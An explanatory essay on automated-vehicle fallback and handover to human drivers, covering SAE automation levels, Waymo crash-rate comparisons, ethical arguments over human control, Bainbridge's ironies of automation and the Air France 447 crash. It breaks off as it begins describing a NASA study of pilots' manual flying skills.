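# When an automated vehicle should hand control to a person: hardware failure, hacking and the limits of human intervention

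## Automated driving, fallback and the ways control can change hands

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself, at least on certain roads and in certain conditions. The hardware and software that do the driving are called its automated driving system (ADS). Some automated vehicles have a person behind the steering wheel who may have to take over. Others, such as robotaxis (driverless taxis), carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both kinds sometimes break down or encounter roads or weather that their designers did not plan for, and control may then have to pass from the ADS to something or someone else.

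Suppose a car is doing 110 kilometres an hour on a motorway, with the ADS driving and the person in the driver's seat reading, when a radar sensor fails. The cameras, brakes and steering still work, but the car can no longer reliably detect objects ahead of it. Its software could slow the car and carry on with the remaining sensors, or steer for the hard shoulder. An alarm could call the person in the driver's seat back to the wheel, or an operator in a control room could look at the camera pictures and advise. The car's designers have to decide in advance who should act, because there may be only seconds to do it.

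SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard vocabulary for automated driving, describes nearly the same case. The ADS issues an alert, slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds to give the person time to take over in an orderly way. A car of another design would handle the same radar failure without involving anyone. The two cars differ in the role their designers gave the person on board, and clarifying that role is the first purpose SAE International lists for its terms.

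### The driving task and its limits

In this vocabulary, driving means performing the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip, so a robotaxi passenger who changes the destination halfway is not driving, and neither is the employee who sends the car out in the morning.

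An ADS does all of this task, but usually only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its designers built it for. One of SAE International's examples is a feature that works only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Another is a vehicle that stays on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour. Utah law also defines the concept, and its definition covers limits on speed, geography and time of day (Utah Legislature, 2026).

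An ADS can lose its ability to drive reliably when a component malfunctions, either in the ADS itself or elsewhere in the vehicle. It can also lose that ability when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, even if every component is working.

The limit of the domain is not always clear. SAE International describes a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines and reaches a short stretch where they are hard to see. The feature keeps driving by combining data from its sensors, using a digital map or following the car in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, the ADS prompts the person to drive. Hacking does not fit this scheme well, because a hacked car may have no faulty parts and may still be within its domain.

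### Who watches the road and who provides the fallback

Fallback is what a person or the vehicle does when the automated driving system (ADS) can no longer drive as intended. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Only Levels 2 to 5 matter when deciding who should act after a failure.

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who provides the fallback |
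|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The person, while the system steers and controls speed | The person | The person |
| 3, conditional automation | The ADS, within its domain | The ADS | The person, after a request or an evident failure |
| 4, high automation | The ADS, within its domain | The ADS | The ADS |
| 5, full automation | The ADS, wherever a human driver could | The ADS | The ADS |

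SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. A Level 2 system can hold a lane and keep its distance, but the person remains the driver and must supervise it throughout. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car may offer Level 3 in a motorway traffic jam and Level 2 on other roads. The level also reflects the role the designers gave the person, regardless of what that person does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control (a Level 1 system that keeps a gap to the car ahead) is still the driver, even though they are driving negligently.

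At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat is a fallback user, who need not watch the road but must take over when the ADS requests it. The reader in the car with the dead radar is a fallback user. BSI's *Fallback user* (2023), an entry in a British standards vocabulary, adds that the person must be able to step in within a time that suits the other activities the system allows. In Britain such a person is a "user-in-charge", and the legal duties of the role differ from country to country.

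SAE International expects a fallback user to be receptive, which it distinguishes from monitoring. People notice a fire alarm when it rings, even if they were not monitoring it. Similarly, a fallback user should notice when a front tyre bursts and pulls the car to the left, even if the ADS gives no alert. The user is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror, because that fault is not apparent from the driver's seat and does not affect how the ADS drives.

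A takeover request is the ADS's signal that a person needs to drive. SAE International calls it a "request to intervene", and some regulations call it a "transition demand". For example, the ADS might issue a takeover request when emergency crews are sending motorway traffic down an exit after a serious crash, so that the fallback user can drive the car off the motorway. A Level 3 ADS can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

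At Level 4, nobody has to respond to a request to take over, because the ADS must be able to carry out the fallback itself. Some Level 3 systems can also stop the car unaided in favourable circumstances, such as when there is an empty shoulder beside the lane. They are still Level 3, because Level 4 requires the ADS to be able to stop safely whenever necessary.

New UN rules divide automated driving at much the same point. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle-security products, describes two classes of feature: ADSF-1, which needs a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which does not.

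When a trip cannot or should not continue, the fallback ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. For example, a Level 4 car reaches this condition if it loses its main electrical supply and uses backup power to stop safely. The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". A 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls SAE International's term, "minimal risk condition", ambiguous. The term covers outcomes as different as stopping in the lane, leaving traffic altogether and driving back to the depot.

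A fallback can end with the car continuing its journey. If a Level 3 car comes upon a crash scene that its ADS cannot handle, for example, the fallback user may drive round it and carry on. In other cases, neither a person nor the ADS can perform the fallback. For these, SAE International describes a failure mitigation strategy, a vehicle function separate from the ADS that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if the fallback user never responds or a catastrophic event has disabled the ADS.

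### Where control can go

After a failure, control can pass to an onboard backup system, a person inside the vehicle, a remote operator, or a technician who travels to the vehicle.

A backup within the vehicle can take over without human help. A Level 4 car may carry a spare computing module, which the ADS uses to reach a minimal risk condition if the main one fails. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can keep working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance. For example, "limp-home mode" limits the car's speed or range of manoeuvres. In one of SAE International's examples, a faulty brake makes a Level 4 car pull to the left in stop-and-go traffic. The ADS corrects the steering and drives on in limp-home mode until it can stop safely.

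A person inside the car is not necessarily a fallback user. In a Level 4 car, even someone in the driver's seat is only a passenger while the ADS drives. The car may prompt that passenger to take the wheel after a failure, but it will stop by itself if the passenger does not. Designers may also prevent passengers from taking control at all, to reduce the risk of a crash.

Some roles fall between driver and passenger. *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares terms from many legal and technical frameworks, includes the European Union's "on-board operator". The operator rides in a fully automated vehicle and may request a stop or confirm certain low-speed manoeuvres, but never steers or brakes.

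The main distinction in remote operation is between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, the operator sends information or advice and the ADS keeps driving. For example, when a driverless car stops for a large object in its lane, an assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the ADS to proceed. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle in real time. An operator might use a wireless link to drive a campus delivery vehicle back to its yard after it has parked itself at the roadside because of a fault.

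In remote assistance, a human makes a decision but the ADS keeps control of the vehicle. The human judges that the bag is harmless, and the ADS drives over it. *Automated Driving Roles* lists an even more limited role, the remote monitor, who watches vehicles and raises the alarm but does not command manoeuvres.

SAE International allows the fallback user of a Level 3 vehicle to be remote, but *Automated Driving Roles* points out that the UN rules require the fallback user to be inside the vehicle.

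Some failures can't be handled by software or a remote operator. If a car's computers and radio link both fail in the middle of a junction, someone has to go to the car. Japanese law has a term for this person, which the glossary translates as "on-site response operator". The operator goes to the scene of a crash or incident and takes the measures needed to prevent danger on the road. Control may also pass from one recipient to another during a single incident. The campus delivery vehicle, for example, reached the roadside through its own fallback, and the remote driver took charge only after it had stopped.

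### Requested or unrequested, planned or sudden

The vehicle starts a handover by issuing a takeover request, but a person can start one too. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* lists, among the Level 3 roles, that the fallback user becomes the driver when they request that the ADS disengage. Taking control without being asked is called an override. The term also applies when the vehicle acts against a person's input, for instance by braking while the driver is still pressing the accelerator.

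Handovers also differ in how much warning there is. A traffic-jam feature works only in dense motorway traffic, so a person will have to drive again when the jam clears or the car leaves the motorway. If the route is known, the ADS can make a planned handover, issuing its request well before the exit, on a quiet stretch of road. The radar failure comes without warning, so the handover that follows is an emergency one.

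Either the vehicle or the fallback user can start a planned or emergency handover. A fallback user who wants to drive the last few kilometres starts a planned handover and can wait for a convenient moment. If a tyre bursts and the user feels the car lurch, they start an emergency handover, possibly before any alert sounds. In SAE International's example of a burst tyre, the person takes the wheel, switches on the hazard lights and pulls over to the nearest shoulder.

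### What the designer has to settle

"Control" can mean more than physically driving the vehicle. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance. Passengers cannot drive a robotaxi that has no pedals, but the people who tested and approved it may have good grounds for trusting how it will behave.

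Anyone choosing between such arrangements therefore needs to know what human control is for. A person might be at the wheel to prevent crashes that the ADS cannot, or to make someone accountable for the car's behaviour, and a design that serves one purpose may do little for the other.

A handover cannot begin until a sensor, a piece of software or a person detects the fault. A radar that has stopped sending data is fairly easy to detect, but one that wrongly shows an empty road gives the same signal as a working radar on a road that really is empty.

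The remaining question is who should respond to a given failure, at a given speed, with whoever happens to be in the car.

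## The argument for keeping human control for exceptional conditions

One answer is that a person should drive only when the ADS cannot. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Within its operational design domain, the ADS drives more safely than the person who would otherwise be driving.
2. A person who takes control without needing to therefore makes a crash more likely.
3. Some failures and conditions leave the ADS unable to drive.

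The conclusion is that people should control the vehicle in those conditions and in no others.

Few people would dispute that an ADS sometimes becomes unable to drive, for example when a radar fails or fog sets in. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the ADS is otherwise the safer driver. If that claim is false, a person who chooses to take the wheel at other times adds no danger and may reduce it, so there is no reason to make them wait for an emergency.

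Even if the ADS is safer on average, it is hard to tell in advance which interventions are unnecessary, because a crash rate is averaged over millions of miles and people choose when to intervene. A person who takes the wheel out of boredom replaces a safer driver with a worse one, but one who brakes because the car has not reacted to a cyclist may prevent a collision, or cause one by stopping in front of a lorry. To find out whether interventions prevent more collisions than they cause, researchers would have to compare driverless cars with identical cars in which a person can override the ADS.

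The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. An ADS that can no longer drive normally may still be able to stop the car. Handing control to a person makes sense only if that person is likely to do better than the ADS would by stopping, and someone who was reading a moment ago at 110 kilometres an hour may not be. The argument therefore supports keeping people from driving while the ADS works much more strongly than it supports giving them control when the ADS fails.

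### Crash rates of driverless cars

Most of the evidence that an ADS can drive more safely than a person comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

It was hard to count crashes the same way for Waymo's cars and human drivers. US regulators required companies to report even light scrapes, but people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. So the researchers read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 crashes involving Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. People drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas. Both totals exclude motorways,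 where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The table breaks this result down. A rate ratio below 1 means Waymo crashed less often per mile. The 95% confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, and if it includes 1, the two rates may not differ.

| Crashes | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
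|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
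| Causing a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is greatest in crashes that a driver can usually avoid alone, such as running into the car in front. It is smaller and less certain when someone else runs into the Waymo car. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

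Taken at face value, these rates mean that an average person driving in place of Waymo's ADS adds about 2.8 crashes per million miles, or one every 360,000 miles. The added risk of a single short drive is tiny, and the total becomes large only when many people drive often.

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. Waymo estimates that average drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over that distance, while its cars had 15. For cyclists the numbers were 65 and 9, so the unfavourable but very uncertain cyclist figure in the table looks like chance variation in a small sample. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers,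 *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles.

The size of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human crash rate. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put that rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the dense, crash-prone districts where its cars do most of their driving. Both adjustments are defensible. Waymo's cars have about 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the lower estimate and 90% fewer on the higher one.

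### What the comparisons leave open

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty when they crashed, so they had no occupants who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates how much this matters, using driverless crashes from all US operators. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44% for driverless crashes with a passenger on board, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They cannot explain all of Waymo's advantage, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment, the same reduction as for injuries.

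Choosing which human drivers to compare with the ADS is a harder problem. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a driverless service "safe". The argument holds only if the ADS is safer than whoever would otherwise take the wheel, who may be sober and careful. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that used a stricter comparison, with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Its cars still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. But drivers of newer cars also include drunk people, and nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

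Fatal crashes are too rare for the IIHS data to show whether Waymo's driverless cars have fewer of them than human drivers. The cars had none in the 50 million miles, but at the human rate they would have had only about one. By a common statistical rule of thumb, zero fatal crashes over that distance is compatible with a true rate nearly three times the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare fatalities separately. It instead cites its own simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its ADS avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, the simulations include only situations in which people had failed to avoid a fatal crash.

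There is even less evidence about other companies' cars. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operations in 2023, but could not calculate a crash rate without mileage data. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit them, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. The pattern persisted when Jang left out Waymo, although the confidence interval became wide. But the mix of crash types does not measure how often a company's cars crash, so a fleet with the same pattern could still be more dangerous than human drivers.

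None of these figures covers the car with the failed radar, a Level 3 car on a motorway. Level 3 cars are very rare, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. The evidence that the ADS drives more safely is strong for one company on city streets, but a manufacturer of a Level 3 motorway feature would have to produce its own evidence.

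Waymo's cars can request remote assistance, which the company says is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash rate therefore reflects the ADS and its assistants together, and doesn't show how the ADS would perform without human help. The data also can't show whether Waymo's cars would be safer with a person on board who could override the ADS, because the company publishes mileage only for trips without a human driver.

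### Why "94% human error" proves little

Before driverless fleets had crash records, supporters of automation often relied on the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. *When human beings are like drunk robots* (Sparrow and Howard, 2017) gives the figure as "over 90 percent". The claim seems to imply that a car without a human driver would avoid nearly all crashes.

The percentage of crashes attributed to human error describes crashes that happened while people did almost all the driving, so almost all the driving errors were bound to be theirs. If computers did all the driving, nearly every driving error would be a computer's, but that would not show that people drive better. Comparing the two requires the number of crashes each has per mile, which the percentage does not measure.

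The percentage of crashes caused by human error also leaves out the mistakes that only a machine would make. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, 94 of them through human error. An automated driving system that avoids those 94 but causes 100 of its own would have 106 crashes over the same distance. Some automated cars have failed in unfamiliar ways. For example, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit and thrown into its path.

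Finally, crash statistics record people's failures but omit the far more numerous occasions when they avoided a crash, for instance by noticing that a child was about to run after a ball. An ADS has to match those successes too. The Waymo comparisons are better evidence because their crash counts reflect both the crashes that automation prevents and those that a person would have avoided.

### The case against human driving

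The philosophers Sparrow and Howard start from the same safety premise but reach a more radical conclusion. They argue that it is wrong to sell driverless vehicles as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers, and that it should be illegal for people to drive once driverless vehicles pose less risk to other people than human drivers do.

They argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives, but have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it. Societies already ban drunk driving on this principle. A drunk driver may well get home without hitting anyone, but the trip exposes other people to more risk than necessary. They call a sober person who takes the wheel of a car that could drive itself more safely "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because that person also adds an unnecessary risk.

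They expect cheaper insurance for people who give up driving, and lawsuits against those who take the wheel and hurt someone, to discourage people from driving.

On the streets where Waymo operates, their condition may already be met. Waymo counts injuries to anyone in a crash, not only to its passengers, and reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with the 93 it would expect average drivers to have had. The charge of needless risk still applies mainly to someone who switches off an ADS that could have driven, because a person whose car has no ADS has no safer driver to hand over to.

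Sparrow and Howard, however, would not accept the argument's conclusion about exceptional conditions. They think relying on ordinary people as a backup is dangerous, because people soon stop paying attention to a car that nearly always drives well. They also doubt that remote operators could take over in time, because an operator would know even less about the situation than someone in the car. They want manufacturers to build Level 4 cars instead. They see people's unreliability as a reason to keep them from driving even when the ADS fails.

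### Autonomy, fairness and mixed traffic

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, opposed making automation compulsory merely because it is safer. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car industry executives. The commission held that personal autonomy includes making objectively unreasonable choices. It wrote that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom" and held that democracies have to weigh the two against each other.

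This reply works best for risks that people take with their own lives. It is less convincing against Sparrow and Howard, who are concerned about pedestrians who never chose to be at risk. The Commission's own examples of free but unreasonable choices include aggressive driving, which endangers others as much as the driver. Elsewhere, though, the Commission says that regulation must balance freedom of choice against other people's freedom and safety. The Commission and Sparrow and Howard therefore disagree about how much extra risk to others the freedom to drive is worth. Sparrow and Howard admit that societies already tolerate a good deal of risk, since governments do not impose lower speed limits even though these would save lives.

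Sparrow and Howard themselves discuss a different problem, which is fairness. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so an ADS could be safer than the average driver and still be worse than most drivers. If ten people drive equal distances, and nine have 2 crashes per million miles each while the tenth has 22, the average is 4. An ADS with 3 crashes per million miles would be safer than that average but worse than nine of the ten drivers.

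If a government made all ten use that ADS, total crashes would fall from 40 to 30 for every million miles each person travels. The nine careful drivers would be in more crashes so that the tenth driver, and the people that driver would have hit, could be in fewer. A utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total effects, would accept that. Someone who thinks each person is owed separate consideration might insist that the ADS outperform most drivers, or even the best one, before the government requires it.

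Sparrow and Howard reply that governments should reason as utilitarians about public health, and that engineers who can build a vehicle that outperforms the average driver will soon build one that outperforms the best. The Waymo data do not yet confirm this prediction. Still, unneeded control by an unusually good driver might not add risk, which weakens the claim that unneeded human control always does.

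Sparrow and Howard put the average age of a car at 11.4 years in the United States and 9.8 in the European Union, so human drivers will share the road with automated cars for many years. This mix creates its own dangers, since people may cut in front of automated cars, expecting the cars to give way. Sparrow and Howard also report that most collisions in early trials happened when a driverless car stopped and people nearby did not expect it to.

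Later figures on this are more reassuring. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven ones, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Sharing the road with human drivers seems to reduce the benefit of automation but not eliminate it.

Sparrow and Howard suggest two compromises for this period. Governments could require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual controls, or could ban manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves. Only the second would let a person take over, and only if the law made an exception for failures.

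### The German Commission on handovers and safe stops

The German commission also considered what should happen in a failure. One of its twenty rules applies the same safety premise, making approval of an automated system depend on "a positive balance of risks" compared with human driving.

Rule 17 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving requires engineers to design highly automated vehicles so that "the need for an abrupt handover of control to the driver" is "virtually obviated". Under Rule 19, a vehicle in an emergency "must autonomously, i.e. without human assistance, enter into a 'safe condition'". The commission did not define that condition and called for an internationally harmonised definition.

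For cars that share the driving with a person, the Commission allowed the system to hand over control when it can no longer guarantee safe driving, provided that the driver gets an appropriate transition period. If there is no time for that, the vehicle must "by way of exception" keep control while it reaches a minimal risk condition.

Under the argument for exceptional human control, a working ADS normally drives and people take over in emergencies. The Commission would instead call on the driver for problems that leave time to respond, and leave the most urgent ones to the vehicle. If the ADS receives a report of heavy snow ten kilometres ahead, which is outside its operational design domain, it can warn the person and give them time to prepare. But if a sensor fails just before a bend, the car has to slow and stop by itself.

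The word "exceptional" is ambiguous. A condition can be exceptional because the ADS was not built for it or because it arises with almost no warning. People may be useful in the first case, since they can make sense of things the system's designers never considered, but they are much less useful when there is almost no warning. A rule that gives people control in "exceptional conditions" without separating the two would give them control in some of the cases where they can help least.

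The Commission's reasons concern responsibility as well as safety. Under Rule 16, the division of responsibility between person and vehicle must be clear at every moment, and each handover should be recorded. A driver who receives control a second before a crash might appear in that record as the person in charge, although they could have done nothing to prevent it.

### Meaningful human control

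Some people want a driver at the wheel because they want a human to remain in charge, regardless of crash rates. Philosophers have tried to define what being in charge means when a machine does the work. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners feared that machines would kill without anyone being responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) turned the idea into two conditions that a designer could try to meet.

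They call the first condition "tracking". The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose the designers of a car want it to protect children. The car tracks that reason if it slows down beside a school when children are leaving, but not if it just keeps to the speed limit while they are stepping off the pavement.

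The other condition, "tracing", requires that someone can always trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or operation. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, explain that this person must understand both what the system can do and that others may hold them morally responsible for its behaviour, so a signature on a form is not enough.

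Neither condition requires anyone to steer. Calvert and colleagues say the vehicle's behaviour may trace back to a driver, but equally to an ADS designer or an employee in a control centre. For example, a robotaxi might pull over when its radar fails because an engineer chose that response to protect passengers and other road users. If the engineer has tested the response, knows where it might go wrong and accepts responsibility for it, the car is under meaningful human control as it pulls over, even if the only person inside is asleep.

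A person can hold the wheel without having meaningful control. Calvert and colleagues call the ability to work a vehicle's steering and pedals "operational control", and they conclude from crash studies that drivers in emergencies have had this ability but could not use it effectively. These drivers were supposed to act, according to both the manufacturer and the law. They may still be legally responsible, but that is a separate matter from whether they had control.

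A lack of knowledge can have the same effect. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensors triggered a new automatic control system. According to Calvert and colleagues, the pilots did not know that the aircraft had this system. Despite their training, they could not understand what the aircraft was doing in time to stop it. A fallback user who does not know that the radar has failed, or what the car can still do without it, is in a similar position with far less training.

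The theory is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. Calvert and colleagues allow for both an individual's immediate wishes and a society's general values, which can conflict. A drunk passenger may want to take the wheel of a car that is driving well, while everyone else on the road has good reason to want the car to refuse. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, apply the tracking condition to cars that both a person and a computer can drive, where such conflicts are likely. Designers have to decide whose reasons take priority before they can decide when the car should let someone override it.

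## The objection that people are least able to help when they rarely drive

If people drive only when the ADS cannot, they will drive very little, and most of that driving will be difficult. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why such an arrangement tends to undermine itself. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers already did much of the routine work and people took over in abnormal conditions.

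She starts with how engineers divide the work. They automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they cannot work out how to automate. The operator therefore gets the hard tasks, often as an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Engineers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of problems once the system is running.

### What people lose when a machine does the routine work

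Physical skill fades without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and it settles quickly, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct, so the process swings around the target. Bainbridge argues that an expert who has only watched for months may perform like a beginner again, and may be unable to tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. A driver who takes over a weaving car has the same difficulty, because the cause could be a damaged tyre or too much steering.

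When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But an operator who is out of practice is likely to be less skilled, and will probably also have more to do than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Many operators of automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that later generations would lack those skills. Similarly, most of today's fallback users learned to drive before they had an ADS, so tests on them may overstate how well people who grow up with automation will cope.

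Even a skilled and knowledgeable person needs to know what is happening now. Plant operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once has no time to do this. When the radar fails, a person reading in the driver's seat can look up and see the lorry ahead, but may not know that a motorcycle has been in the blind spot for the past minute.

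Asking the person to watch the machine does not solve this. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something that rarely changes. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the computer was given the job because it makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can, a person also cannot check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

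The difficulty of keeping watch mainly affects Level 2 drivers and people who supervise test vehicles. A fallback user may know even less about the traffic when the takeover request comes.

Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. A person backing up an ADS may likewise become worse at taking over as the ADS improves. Even so, more reliable automation need not cause more crashes overall. Suppose an ADS needs a person once every 1,000 hours and the person fails 1% of the time. There is then one failed takeover every 100,000 hours. If a better ADS needs help only once every 10,000 hours, and the less practised person now fails 5% of the time, there is one failed takeover every 200,000 hours. Failed takeovers are half as frequent, although each takeover is five times as likely to fail. The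 objection is therefore much stronger against relying on people to handle the remaining failures than against automating routine driving.

### Air France 447

The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 shows how quickly a takeover from automation can go wrong, even for trained professionals. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed its last minutes from flight recorders that had lain on the Atlantic seabed for almost two years.

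The aircraft measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. At about 35,000 feet, at night and in cloud, ice crystals probably blocked them. The speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain had just left for a rest, so two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

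| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up sharply |
| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The speed display on the left becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
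| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns as the aircraft begins to fall at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end just before the aircraft hits the sea |

Everyone on board died. The crew had more than four minutes, but an ordinary correction would have worked for only a small part of that time. The aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA judged that by the two-minute mark, only an exceptionally purposeful crew that understood the situation might have recovered.

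The aircraft's climb before the stall came mostly from the pilot's own inputs, and the missing speed readings alone would not have made it climb and stall. The BEA simulated the flight up to the start of the stall and found that, without any pilot inputs, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but hardly changed its pitch or height. Investigators attributed the pilot's inputs partly to surprise and a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

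The cockpit gave the crew poor information. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but they did not display a message about it. The pilots saw only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings used for the stall warning, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up.

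Both co-pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator in the previous six months, but the exercise did not include the flood of messages that appeared over the Atlantic. Neither had trained for the problem at high altitude. This closely fits Bainbridge's account, because they had thousands of flying hours between them but almost no experience of the task that the automation handed back.

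Such handovers do not usually end in disaster. The BEA studied 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and all of them stayed within safe limits. Yet none of the crews appears to have applied the written procedure for the failure, and four did not correctly identify the problem. Because the flights ended safely, the manufacturer, the airline and the regulators continued to treat the procedure as a safeguard.

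When an automated system hands over control because its sensors disagree, the person receives the same doubtful information that the system has just rejected. If the screen does not show which readings are suspect, the person has less information than the system had. A car whose radar and cameras disagree could instead hold its lane and slow down while it signals for help and displays what has failed. The BEA's simulation gives some support for delaying the handover in this way, although the aircraft would still have needed something to keep its wings level.

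Much about the accident was specific to flying. An aircraft cannot pull over, stalls have no direct equivalent on the road, and neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with the controls. Drivers are also more familiar with braking and steering than these pilots were with flying manually at high altitude, and they can usually see the road. But drivers have had far less training, and a car on a motorway can hit something within seconds.

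### Which flying skills survive

A single accident cannot show how common these weaknesses are. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different amounts of automation. Another pilot in the cockpit carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

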